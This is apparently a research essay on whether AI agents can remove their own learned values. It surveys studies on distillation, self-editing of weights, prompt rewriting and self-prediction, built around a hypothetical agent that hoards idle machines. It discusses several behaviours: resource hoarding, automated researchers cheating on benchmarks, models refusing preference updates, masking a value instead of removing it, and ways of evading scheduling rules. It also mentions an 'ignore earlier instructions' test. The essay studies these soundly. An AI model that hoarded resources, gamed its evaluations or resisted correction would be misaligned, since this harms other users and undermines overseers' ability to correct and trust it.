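With a second family, OLMo, the median rise was 9.6 points between copies of one model and 2.5 points when both the starting weights and the training text differed. Transfer apparently doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is strongest between copies of the same model. This favours the fresh student, but the students in these comparisons were pretrained models, not blank networks, and a blank student trains on far more of its teacher's output. It also learns from the teacher's full probabilities, which can carry a preference even when the text doesn't. When Tang and colleagues used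 probabilities, the biased teacher ranked words related to its favoured animal among its ten most likely next words over a hundred times as often as the original model did.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect, in its title, to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. But Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so distillation into a fresh network, which also trains all the weights, may not avoid the effect.

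The trait that passes from teacher to student may not be a value either. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that an experiment with an owl-loving teacher can't show whether the student has acquired the love of owls or only the idea of them. Similarly, a student of the hoarding agent might mention spare machines more often but still hand them back. Raising the price of an idle machine, as in the earlier tests, would show whether the student values keeping machines or only mentions them more.

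A trait can also be stored outside the weights. Many optimisers keep a running average of recent gradients, which influences later updates. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) trained one copy of a small Qwen model on numbers from an owl-loving teacher model and another on neutral numbers, then moved only the running average from the first copy to the second. The transfer left the second copy's weights and answers unchanged, so no test of the model could have found a difference at that point. Over further training without any owl-related data, its weights and internal signals drifted away from where they would have gone without the transfer.

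In Xu's main experiment, the stored trace's effect on behaviour depended on the training that followed. The same trace made owls less likely after one kind of further training, more likely after another, and made almost no difference after a third. These runs lasted only 8 to 16 updates, so they are weak evidence about long training. Developers can easily remove the trace held in the optimiser by starting each stage with a new one, but some of the trace had already passed into the weights.

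### A value that nobody labelled

The methods differ most in what developers must know, and when.

| Method | What developers must know | Compute | Abilities lost in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn-and-Distill | A small forget set, after training | About a full training run | Those the teacher lost during suppression |
| UNDO | The same | 60–80% of retraining at full strength | Six points on a general exam for Gemma, at a mild setting |
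| Filtering | The topic, and labels for all the text, before training | No extra training | Mainly knowledge close to the topic |
| Suppression during pretraining | The same | One extra update in 50 | Little in general, more in biology |
| SGTM | The topic, and labels for part of the text, before training | 5–6% more | A little general knowledge |
| Invariance or spectral updates | Forget and retain sets, after training | Close to ordinary unlearning | Depends on the unlearning method |

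Filtering, suppression during pretraining and SGTM must be in place before the network learns the material, so developers who notice a value only after training would have to train a new network to use them. These methods also suit topics better than values. The agent's hoarding, for example, came from rewards for its own runs, so there is no document to leave out. If the developers had foreseen the problem and confined what the agent learned from the crowded jobs to reserved weights, deleting those weights would also have deleted much of its planning.

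Methods that change the updates can be applied to a network that is already trained, but they need examples that isolate what should be removed. For hazardous biology, a collection of papers is enough. For the agent, a log of an idle machine reflects the value, but also the forecast behind it and a good deal of ordinary work, and the developers may not know which runs the value affected.

Distillation is more promising because its second stage uses unlabelled text. Labels are useful only for making a well-behaved teacher, which can also be made in other ways. Reward training such as PEARL needs a score for the agent's choices, which the paired jobs could supply. Even an instruction may be enough. *DUET* (2026) prompts a model to avoid a topic, then trains that behaviour into the weights. When both versions were told to ignore earlier instructions, the prompted model's score for giving the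 Harry Potter answers it was supposed to avoid rose from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40.6. The trained version's score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This tests resistance to a prompt, and resistance to further training could be quite different.

The agent's developers could instruct it to return every machine it doesn't need, keep only the runs in which it did so and still prepared for growth, and train a student network on those runs. A new network used as the student would have to be pretrained from scratch. A copy of the agent saved before it saw the crowded cluster would need far less training because it already has general knowledge, and it has never hoarded. But the teacher descends from that same copy, and Tang and colleagues found the strongest transfer between models related in this way.

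The developers could measure that risk by training two students from the saved copy, one on the repaired agent's runs and one on runs with the same decisions from an unrelated model, and comparing how fast each learns to hoard. If the first learns faster, the repaired agent's runs have passed on some of the old value. The developers could also skip the teacher and repeat the later training from the saved copy with a better mixture of jobs. This would take more compute than distillation, but the new model couldn't inherit the old value from a teacher.

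## What means a model has for changing itself

Developers apply distillation, filtering and retraining to a network. The agent with the spare machines has itself asked to have its learned value removed, so what it could do with its own tools also matters. By late 2026, language models had rewritten their own instructions, designed the training of other models and edited weights directly, including their own.

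### Rewriting its own instructions

The easiest thing for a model to change is its system prompt. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to do this. Each started with an empty prompt and repeatedly drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that it had finished. In a third of the 54 runs, the model had no assigned goal. In another third it had to make itself happier, and in the rest it had to make itself better, in whatever sense it chose. Stroganov normally limited runs to 20 rounds but let one continue for 101.

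Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, starting with the first version. No model gave itself deceiving people or seeking power as a value. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, so the prompts seem mostly to describe what training had already produced.

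Stated values could also disappear. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt no longer had the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier one contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter prompt didn't mention helpfulness or uncertainty, but when the model compared it with a 50-word version in more than 15 test scenarios, it found no loss of ability. A model trained to be helpful presumably stays helpful when its prompt stops mentioning helpfulness.

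The agent could also add an order to its prompt to return every machine it doesn't need. This wouldn't change its weights, and the order would last only as long as the prompt. If the agent still hoarded machines whenever something else in its input outweighed the order, the order would have masked its tendency to hoard without removing it.

To test whether the rewriting had changed the models' answers, Stroganov had the models answer some of their own test questions under an old prompt and under the one that replaced it. The same model then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which, and a preference counted only if the model chose the same answer after the order was swapped.

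| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o had described its rewrites as significant improvements, but couldn't tell the results apart. GPT-5.1 more often preferred the prompt it had replaced. Most of the wins for the two Claude models came from their first prompt, which replaced an empty one. None of the models' 631 notes and explanations raised the possibility that the result of a single test conversation might be due to chance.

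These comparisons show whether a model can detect a difference in its own answers, and the rest of the study measures the wording of prompts. Neither gives evidence that a value changed, and the prompts did not change the network itself.

### Designing another model's training

Training does change a model's weights. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher to design training for a smaller model. They gave it ten faults to reduce, one at a time, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and power seeking, which they define as covert or harmful action for a needless advantage. Power seeking in this sense is similar to the agent's hoarding.

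Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, wrote up a method before seeing any results, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The rules banned benchmark questions from the training data, as well as answers written by the researcher or by any larger model. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

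$$\text{closed}=\frac{s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}}}{1-s_{\text{before}}}$$

The researchers had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together and takes the root. Suppose a model starts at 60% on two benchmarks. If both rise to 80%, each share is 0.5 and so is the mean. If one rises to 96% and the other stays at 60%, the shares are 0.9 and 0, so a method that fixes behaviour on only one test scores 0.

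For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted. In simulated conversations of one, three and five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better for almost every combination of fault and length. Methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. The evaluation disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

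The automated researchers outdid the best proposals from 28 human researchers on all seven faults the humans addressed. The comparison is uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which monitoring found cheating. The cheating included resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, and building training data that imitated the benchmark.

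In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples improved the early version's scores on the same ten faults, bringing them close to the released version's. The improvement was shown only on these measures.

Of all the changes models have made to themselves or each other, this probably comes closest to a change of value. Power seeking fell on a held-out benchmark, in long conversations and in other, larger models, which suggests something broader than a new habit of phrasing. But these tests measure how widely the improvement spreads, not relearning. In He and colleagues' insecure-code models, repairs that looked about equally good at first differed greatly in durability. To show that the value was removed, a researcher would also have to compare the repaired models with oracle models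 in a relearning test.

An agent could presumably have a copy of itself trained this way. The updates would be the same as those its developers would make, with the same risks of masking and entanglement.

### Editing its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models direct access to their weights and blocked every form of training. They mainly studied a version of Qwen3.5, an open model, with 27 billion weights. Its most visible fault was that many of its answers to mathematics problems hit the length limit before they were finished. In one case it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the limit.

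A session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. At each turn the model can run code that reads or changes its weights, answer practice problems with or without the current edit, or inspect its activations on chosen texts. It can run code 200 times and the network 20 times. The model that does the reasoning keeps its original weights, and the edit affects only the test runs.

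One of the supplied tools weakens whatever a matrix of weights *W* writes along a direction *u* of length 1:

$$W'=W-\alpha\,u\,u^{\top}W$$

This makes the earlier edit to activations permanent by building it into the weights, and it harms abilities that overlap with *u* in the same way. With α at 0.05, an output's strength along *u* drops from 2 to 1.9.

In one session, 96% of the model's finished answers were correct, so it concluded that its problem was failing to finish. It compared its average activations on finished and unfinished answers, and weakened the difference in a late layer, where it was large. This made its test results worse. At layer 8 of 64, the model then estimated the direction of the difference from 20 answers of each kind and removed 5% of it from two matrices. Results were better with this edit in three tests, so the model submitted it.

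Those tests were paired, meaning that the edited and unedited networks answered the same problems with the same random seeds. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference in the share of correct answers on problem *i*, the estimated gain over *m* problems and its standard error are

$$\hat\delta=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i d_i,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_i(d_i-\hat\delta)^2}$$

Suppose an edit fixes 14 of 100 answers and breaks 4. The gain is 10 points, with a standard error of about 4. If the edited and original networks had answered separate sets of 100 problems and scored 60% and 50%, the gain would be the same, but the standard error would be about 7 and the result could easily be noise.

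The edit to layer 8 raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each. Fan and colleagues then ran sessions with an extra safeguard, a single test of the finished edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. Two of the three edits it submitted produced significant gains of 4.0 and 6.6 points on the 490 problems.

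The edit behind the gain of 6.6 points added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer, rather than weakening a direction. These layers keep a running memory of the text, and the setting helps determine how fast that memory fades. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of space. The most successful edit was therefore a uniform adjustment throughout the network, which is quite different from finding and removing a particular disposition.

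In Fan and colleagues' work, every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. Their description of a model that keeps getting better from session to session therefore depends on the order of the sessions. If the session with the 6.6-point gain had come before the one with the 4.0-point gain, accuracy would have fallen when the second edit replaced the first.

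### Repairing planted damage

In another task, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with very strong random noise, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values in the copy were corrupt, compared the largest weight with the typical weight in each of many matrices. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than about 162 in any other. The model capped the outsized weights in the damaged matrix and in 19 healthy ones, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

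Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks.

| Size | Session on its own weights | Accuracy of its damaged copy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit, and 90% of its code failed | 0% |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits, which had left it unable to solve any test problem | 0% |
| 9 billion | Submitted an edit that cut accuracy from 47.5% to 0% | 0% |
| 27 billion | Withdrew its edit in one session, gained 1.1 points in the next | 33.0% |

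The 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models mostly added random noise to their weights and guessed again when a test went badly. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This pattern is suggestive, but it is based on only one complete session per task for each of the smaller models. The largest model also ended its session on its own weights without making an edit when it had the same length limit as the smaller models.

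The repair is weak evidence about values, because ordinary training builds a value through many small updates, which would presumably not leave one matrix with weights over a thousand times the typical size.

### What other editors can change

Models have edited other models' weights for a wider range of purposes. Von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, set ten configurations of editing models to work on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, again without gradients. The tasks included making "saffron" mean a cube, avoiding a certain word, updating a fact and answering in another language. The score for each task is

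$$\text{reward}=\max\!\left(0,\frac{e-b}{1-b}\right)r$$

where *b* and *e* are the shares of target questions that the model gets right before and after the edit, and *r* is the share of previously correct control questions that it still gets right. An edit that lifts success from 20% to 60% and preserves 95% of the controls earns 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48.

The best editor, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 0.46. Editors often succeeded in changing the meaning of a word or classification labels, but none made the model answer in a structured data format by default. Success at one kind of task poorly predicted success at others.

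One task targets something closer to a disposition. The edited model has to keep a correct answer when someone confidently suggests a wrong one, and the controls check that it still accepts correct suggestions. A model that rejected every suggestion would fail these controls, which serve the same purpose as the agent's paired jobs. The best average reward was 0.50. The same editor averaged 0.29 when it reasoned for longer, but each figure covers only three attempts. Even in this task, the tester knows the correct answer to every question in advance.

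Ordinary training can achieve much the same result as a leading model editing weights directly. In an earlier demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in a Qwen model to stop it from getting stuck in loops. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained versions of the same model on its own correct answers, changing only between 140 and 139,750 selected weights. Within a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model solved 15.4% of a set of math problems, and the trained versions solved 39.0% to 45.5%. Training took two to nine minutes, and 50 examples were enough for one of the smaller edits.

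Which edit was better depended on the length limit. The trained edits did better up to about 16,000 tokens, but at 32,768 Astra's edit reached 52.1% and the best full-strength trained edit reached 45.7%. Astra's edit combined with a half-strength trained edit reached 62.2%, so the two edits did different things. Syed didn't test the 27-billion-parameter model's edit of itself, and ordinary training might compare differently there.

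Part of the trained edit was almost the same as adding a constant to the activations at every position, because it mainly changed the weights of channels whose activity hardly varied. When Syed instead added three fixed lists of numbers to the untouched model, it matched the accuracy of a version trained only on those channels. The edits also added little reasoning ability, since the untouched model already solved 41.0% of the problems with its written-out thinking switched off.

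This makes it a little more plausible that hoarding also depends on something as small as a single setting. If so, an agent could turn it down by editing very few weights, and later training could turn it back up just as easily.

### A score from outside

In these experiments, the editors depended on a clear signal of failure. In *Keel* (2026), Astra edited small models that answer questions about images. Fan, He and colleagues found that a session allows too few test runs to distinguish an accuracy gain of a few points from noise, whereas the share of answers that end in repetition changes much more when a repair works. Without a diagnosis of the fault, editors that had to raise accuracy mostly submitted no edit. Even with a diagnosis, single sessions were so unreliable that the researchers ran several and chose among the edits using 1,000 held-out questions.

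The 27-billion-parameter model had a similar advantage. A program compared each of its final answers with a reference answer and marked any answer still unfinished at the limit as wrong. The model could use these marks to detect and withdraw failed edits. The agent's hoarding produces no such mark, because the agent finishes its jobs and its output isn't cut off.

Its developers could supply part of what is missing by scoring its choices against the costs of idle machines and late jobs. But somebody has to choose those costs, and the score covers only the jobs in the test. Developers can check a solution to a mathematics problem against a reference answer, but they have no comparable reference for how much an agent should care about spare machines, or about honesty, in every situation it might meet.

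Without an answer key, a model has to judge its own changes, which requires an accurate view of its own dispositions. The models in Stroganov's runs had only their own judgement. GPT-5.1 adopted new prompts whose answers it rated worse than the old prompts' answers when it didn't know which prompt had produced which.

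## Whether an agent could remove one of its own values

The agent with the spare machines could edit its weights, design its own training or ask its developers to do either. The claim that it could rid itself of the hoarding this way rests on five premises:

1. The agent wants the value gone.
2. It can identify the value in itself.
3. Its edit changes the value, and not only the way the value shows.
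4. The edit spares the abilities and other values it needs.
5. The result lasts while the agent goes on learning.

A theorem about idealised agents is relevant to whether an agent would want to remove one of its values, and several experiments are relevant to its self-knowledge. The case for and against the other three premises is mostly argument, though a few small experiments are relevant to parts of it.

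### Reasons for wanting a value gone

An agent that wants machines has a reason to keep wanting them, because a future self that doesn't care about machines will gather fewer. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals for this reason. Everitt, Filan and colleagues made the argument precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and also chooses how its next self will decide. It can do this by choosing that self's utility function, which scores how good each outcome is.

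The result depends on how the agent rates its options. A "realistic" agent gives an action *a* the score

$$Q(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{\text{now}}+\gamma\,V_{\text{now}}(\text{next self})\,\big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over possible outcomes, *u*<sub>now</sub> is the immediate utility, and *V*<sub>now</sub> is the total utility of everything the next self does. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later outcomes count for less. The agent applies its present utility function to both terms, even if its next self will have a different one.

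Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy by this standard, every later version of itself that it creates will also act optimally according to the original utility function. The agent may still make changes that don't reduce utility as measured by that function, such as a rewrite that speeds up its calculations. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own actions lead to.

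Suppose an idle machine does 3 units of harm to other users, as before, and the agent values having it at 4 units. Over 100 jobs that can't grow, keeping one machine each time is worth a net 100 units by the agent's present standard, and releasing them all is worth nothing. Deleting the value would therefore be 100 units worse by that standard, so the agent keeps it. Its concern for other users doesn't change the result, because the calculation already subtracts the harm to them.

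Other kinds of agent do change themselves, but not by deliberately removing a single value. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have next, so it does best by adopting one that gives every outcome the top score. That would remove its wish for machines along with everything else it cares about. An "ignorant" agent expects to keep acting as it does now no matter what it changes about itself, so it may drop a value by accident.

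The agent would want to remove this one value only if one of the theorem's assumptions failed. For example, the agent might care about which values it has. Everitt and colleagues rule out such a preference by assuming that utility doesn't depend on self-modifications as such. If being free of the hoarding were worth 150 units to the agent in itself, removing the value would be 50 units better than keeping it.

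The agent may also have no single utility function. Its desire for spare machines could be strong during a run and almost absent when it reads its logs. It would then see 100 needless machines and a loss of 300 units to other people when reading the logs, but a gain of 100 in the middle of a run. Whether it wants the change therefore depends largely on the context in which it decides. Editing its own weights is a long computing job, so on a busy cluster its desire for spare machines might be strongest while it is making the edit.

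A promise of more work from the developers is a weaker reason. It rewards whatever they can observe, and masking the value would earn the same reward. (An agent without any of these reasons would resist correction, as Everitt and colleagues also point out, but this agent has asked for it.)

The argument so far concerns idealised agents, and the evidence from language models consists of choices in hypothetical cases. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked five open models to approve or decline an update that would replace their "stable preferences" with a different set that served the team equally well. When the models reached a decision, they declined 92 to 100% of the time, although gpt-oss-120b reached one in only 12 of 64 attempts.

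Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model's "I" refers to. The dialogues expressed no preferences or intentions. The table averages the raw rates over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Declines new preferences | Declines new weights |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 97% | 53% |
| Its preferences | 91% | 23% |
| The running process | 90% | 59% |
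| Its weights | 74% | 71% |
| Its goal | 64% | 11% |
| Its family of models | 41% | 5% |

A model that identified with its whole family was far more willing to accept changes to one member. Hao and Ho write that identifying with its preferences made a model 24 points more likely than the untrained version to refuse new preferences, but in their raw rates, refusals fell slightly. The 24-point figure is close to the gap between these models and the other trained versions.

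The scenario gave the models no reason to change, whereas the agent has one, so the high refusal rates are weak evidence that the agent would refuse. The spread in the table is more worrying. If 1,200 dialogues about what a model is can more than halve its refusals, the agent's request might depend on how its developers taught it to describe itself. The agent might then stop making the request after another round of training, perhaps halfway through the repair.

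### Finding the value in itself

The agent learned about its hoarding from the logs of its own runs. Tests of how well language models predict their own behaviour provide little evidence that being the network itself would give the agent better information than the logs do.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject area when the user pushed back. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

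| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given a record of its behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
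| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

More information made models' self-descriptions more accurate, but even when given the exact questions, a model's answers matched its own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 versus 0.25). The models did have differences to describe, and on some tests of agents following company policies, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Larger models weren't detectably better at describing themselves, though the data don't rule out a small improvement.

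The agent also needs to know which changes in its circumstances would make it hoard. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested a similar skill in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* by asking models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, the researchers inserted a short misleading statement into a simple arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the edit would make no difference, but GPT-5.5 then gave a wrong answer in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code would call certain built-in functions, but only one of its five programs did.

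Reward training improved this skill in three families of open models. But a Qwen model trained this way predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did. In another pair, each model did better at predicting itself, so the evidence that models have special access to themselves is mixed. The gains may come mostly from a better general understanding of how language models respond to prompts.

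Training a model for self-knowledge can also change its behaviour, which makes that knowledge out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but their behaviour also changed, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues, however, normally took the correct answers from the model as it was before training, and found that updating those answers along the way made no significant difference, perhaps because the training updates were too small to change the behaviour much. But the agent's edit is supposed to change its behaviour, so it would have to measure its hoarding again after every attempt.

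Some evidence is more favourable. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models described themselves as more harmful, without seeing any examples of their behaviour, and that these descriptions moved back towards normal after realignment. The effect was clear in models trained on bad trivia answers and weaker in models trained on bad code. This can be true even if self-prediction is generally poor, because noticing that one has become broadly worse is easier than ranking dozens of situations by how badly one will behave in each.

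The agent doesn't need special access to itself, though, because it can study its logs and run paired jobs as an outside investigator would. This weaker premise is fairly safe, at least for a value as visible as hoarding. The agent's account of why it keeps machines deserves no more trust than another model's account based on the same logs.

### An agent that marks its own work

Suppose the agent has edited a copy of itself, and the copy hoards fewer machines on ordinary jobs. The agent has to find out whether the value has weakened in general or has only stopped affecting the copy's behavior in the situations tested. The agent itself still has the value, which can distort both the tests it writes and its judgment of the results. If it still considers a tight deadline a good reason to hold machines, it may never think to test the copy under deadlines. It may also judge a needless reserve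 to be prudent.

This objection is an argument rather than an experimental result, but some of Blandfort and Pawar's measurements make it more plausible. On the six test sets where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, the models estimated their own rates at an average of 15 percentage points below their estimates for AI agents in general. When the models were given the exact questions, the gap was still 9 points.

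Writing good tests is hard even without such a bias. Blandfort and Pawar had a separate language model invent new scenarios from descriptions of real tests. The tested models' behaviour in these scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with their behaviour in the real tests, though it reached 0.56 for one set about serious misconduct by agents. Showing the scenario-writing model the real questions didn't raise the average. An agent could therefore run thousands of tests it had invented and still learn little about how it behaves on actual jobs.

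Who writes the tests matters more than their number, as a made-up example shows. Of 100 possible edits, let 5 remove the value, 20 mask it and 75 fail visibly. The agent's tests pass all 5 removals and 18 of the 20 masks. The chance that an edit which passes is a real removal is then

$$\frac{5}{5+18}\approx 22\%$$

If a copy of the agent writes a second set of tests, it will probably overlook the same cases, and the chance will hardly change. If an independent tester catches 80% of the remaining masks, about 3.6 are left and the chance rises to 58%.

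The agent can take precautions against its own bias. It can draw test jobs at random from the company's records instead of inventing them, and hide which version of itself produced each result. It can also let the copy that the developers saved before it encountered a crowded cluster judge the results, since that copy has never hoarded.

An agent can also run more tests than all but a few human testers could. At 1,000 simulated jobs an hour, it would take about three days to run the 73,000 random tests in the earlier calculation of hidden failures. But random sampling would miss any cue that isn't in the records, and none of these precautions tests for relearning.

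### Who judges the damage

The edit may make the agent's forecasts less accurate, or weaken the concern for other users that made it want the change. Losing that concern is harder to correct, because the edited agent would judge itself by its new values and might find nothing wrong.

An agent trying to remove one of its values could edit a copy of itself and let the original decide whether to adopt the edit, much as in Fan and colleagues' self-editing sessions. But the original would still have the value that the edit was meant to remove, and that value could influence its decision. Nobody has tested this with such an agent.

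Suppose an agent places a value of 2 units on an idle machine, and a correctly repaired copy of the agent does not. A job has a 4% chance of growing, and growth without a spare machine would lose 50 units, so releasing the machine has an expected loss of 2 units. Keeping it deprives other users of 3 units. The copy therefore releases the machine. The original values keeping it at 2 + 2 − 3, or 1 unit, so it sees the copy as careless. It would find the same apparent fault in every job with a chance of growth between 2% and 6%, and might reject a perfect repair as damage.

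Where the original and the copy disagree is more informative than either verdict. If they differ only on jobs in that narrow band, the edit has probably changed what it was meant to change. If the copy also releases machines on jobs that will almost certainly grow, it has lost some of its ability to prepare. If the two give different forecasts for jobs that neither will run, the edit has also affected forecasting.

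The premise is therefore easier to defend for planning, which has measurable results, than for the agent's other values. A slight loss of concern for other users might show only when helping them requires the agent to give something up and nobody has specified how much that help is worth.

### While the agent goes on learning

A repaired agent that returns to crowded clusters will face the same rewards that taught it to hoard. It may also learn without any change to its weights, by keeping notes on past jobs and reading them before new ones. For example, it might note that jobs on one cluster tend to grow, and later assume the same of jobs on every cluster. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that agents with lasting memory will accumulate beliefs and habits that change their effective alignment, and that this will be difficult to prevent.

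In a small experiment reported in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini began with a written self-description that favoured careful, qualified answers. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories, and used GPT-4.1 to score how decisive the answers were.

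| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Stored under the decisive description | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Stored under the decisive description | 5.4 |

The style had risen by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of them, or 68%, remained after the description went back to normal. The test used only five tasks and one judging model. It also had no condition in which the agent kept the careful description while it met the same impatient users, so the memories might have made it decisive whatever description it had when it stored them. Under either explanation, the agent with the spare machines could be led to hoard by its old notes even if its weights no longer favoured hoarding. It could delete the notes, but it would lose whatever else it had learned from them.

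Values can also drift when an agent may keep rewriting them. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents worked under written statements of values. When the agents could revise these statements at every iteration, the differences in benchmark results between values shrank to about a third, with the best and worst values moving towards the middle. By contrast, the core values that Stroganov's models shared mostly survived when the models rewrote them. Both experiments dealt with written values, but the results may mean that assigned values fade and values from training return. If so, an agent that learned to hoard in training and then wrote itself a value of restraint might drift back towards hoarding.

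An agent that edits itself repeatedly also risks compounding its mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the theory of Everitt and colleagues to agents with limited rationality. It concludes that imperfect decisions can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially through self-modification, while inaccurate knowledge doesn't have this effect. If, hypothetically, each round of editing preserved 95% of what the agent meant to keep, only 36% would be left after 20 rounds. A few large, well-tested edits would therefore be safer than constant small ones.

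The agent has some control over what it learns next. It can ask its developers to add a penalty for holding machines it doesn't need to every later training run, and to include more jobs in which spare machines are useless. It can repeat its tests after each round and return to a saved version if the hoarding has increased. Developers could do all this without the agent's help, but a willing agent can check every batch of its training data and every note it stores. The result lasts because the agent and its developers maintain it. If the company stops, or a new team removes the penalty because it doesn't know why it is there, the old incentives return.

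### Leaving the value behind in a successor

Instead of repairing itself, the agent could train a successor by distillation. Anything the old weights still encode about hoarding would then matter less, although the successor could learn some of it from the agent's outputs. The agent would also have to decide what to pass on, and another of Hao and Ho's scenarios suggests that models preserve more than they need to.

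In that scenario, a model was about to retire with no backup and chose whether its successor would have its current preferences or different ones. The untrained models kept the current preferences in about 97% of answers, whether the successor was their own or belonged to an unrelated system. This looks more like a general habit of carrying settings over than attachment to their own preferences. An agent with this habit could copy its hoarding into its successor unless someone had explicitly listed hoarding as something to leave out.

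A successor may not count as the same agent, either. When Hao and Ho described another deployment with the same weights, memories and preferences, untrained models identified it as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. Training on dialogues raised this to as much as 83%, so the answer seems to depend heavily on what a model has learned to call "I". People waiting for a machine have no reason to care whether the old agent or a new one releases it, but an agent that wanted to change, rather than be replaced by something better, might care a great deal.

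### A standing rule against acting on the value

The agent could also deliberately suppress the value, keeping it but refusing to act on it. For example, it might follow a rule of returning every machine it isn't using unless the chance that the job will grow is above 6%. Suppression doesn't require editing the weights, so it doesn't risk damaging the agent's ability to plan. The arguments for and against it here are not based on experiments.

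Like an order in its prompt, a rule that the agent merely holds has to outweigh the value each time. Suppose breaking the rule costs the agent *R* units by its own standard. On a job that can't grow, it keeps a machine when

$$v>3+R$$

With *v* at 4 and *R* at 5, the agent obeys the rule. If a tight deadline triples *v* to 12, the agent breaks it. A larger *R* gives more protection, but the agent has to set *R* without knowing how strong the value can become.

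The developers could build the rule into the cluster's scheduling software, which would take back any machine that had been idle for ten minutes. The agent could then no longer keep idle machines past that limit, however strong the value was, but it might find other ways to hoard machines. It could run pointless calculations to keep them busy, or split a job into pieces that each claim a machine. It could also follow the rule and still hoard if the value raised its estimate of growth from 4% to 7%. An independent forecast would prevent that, but the developers would have to watch for other workarounds.

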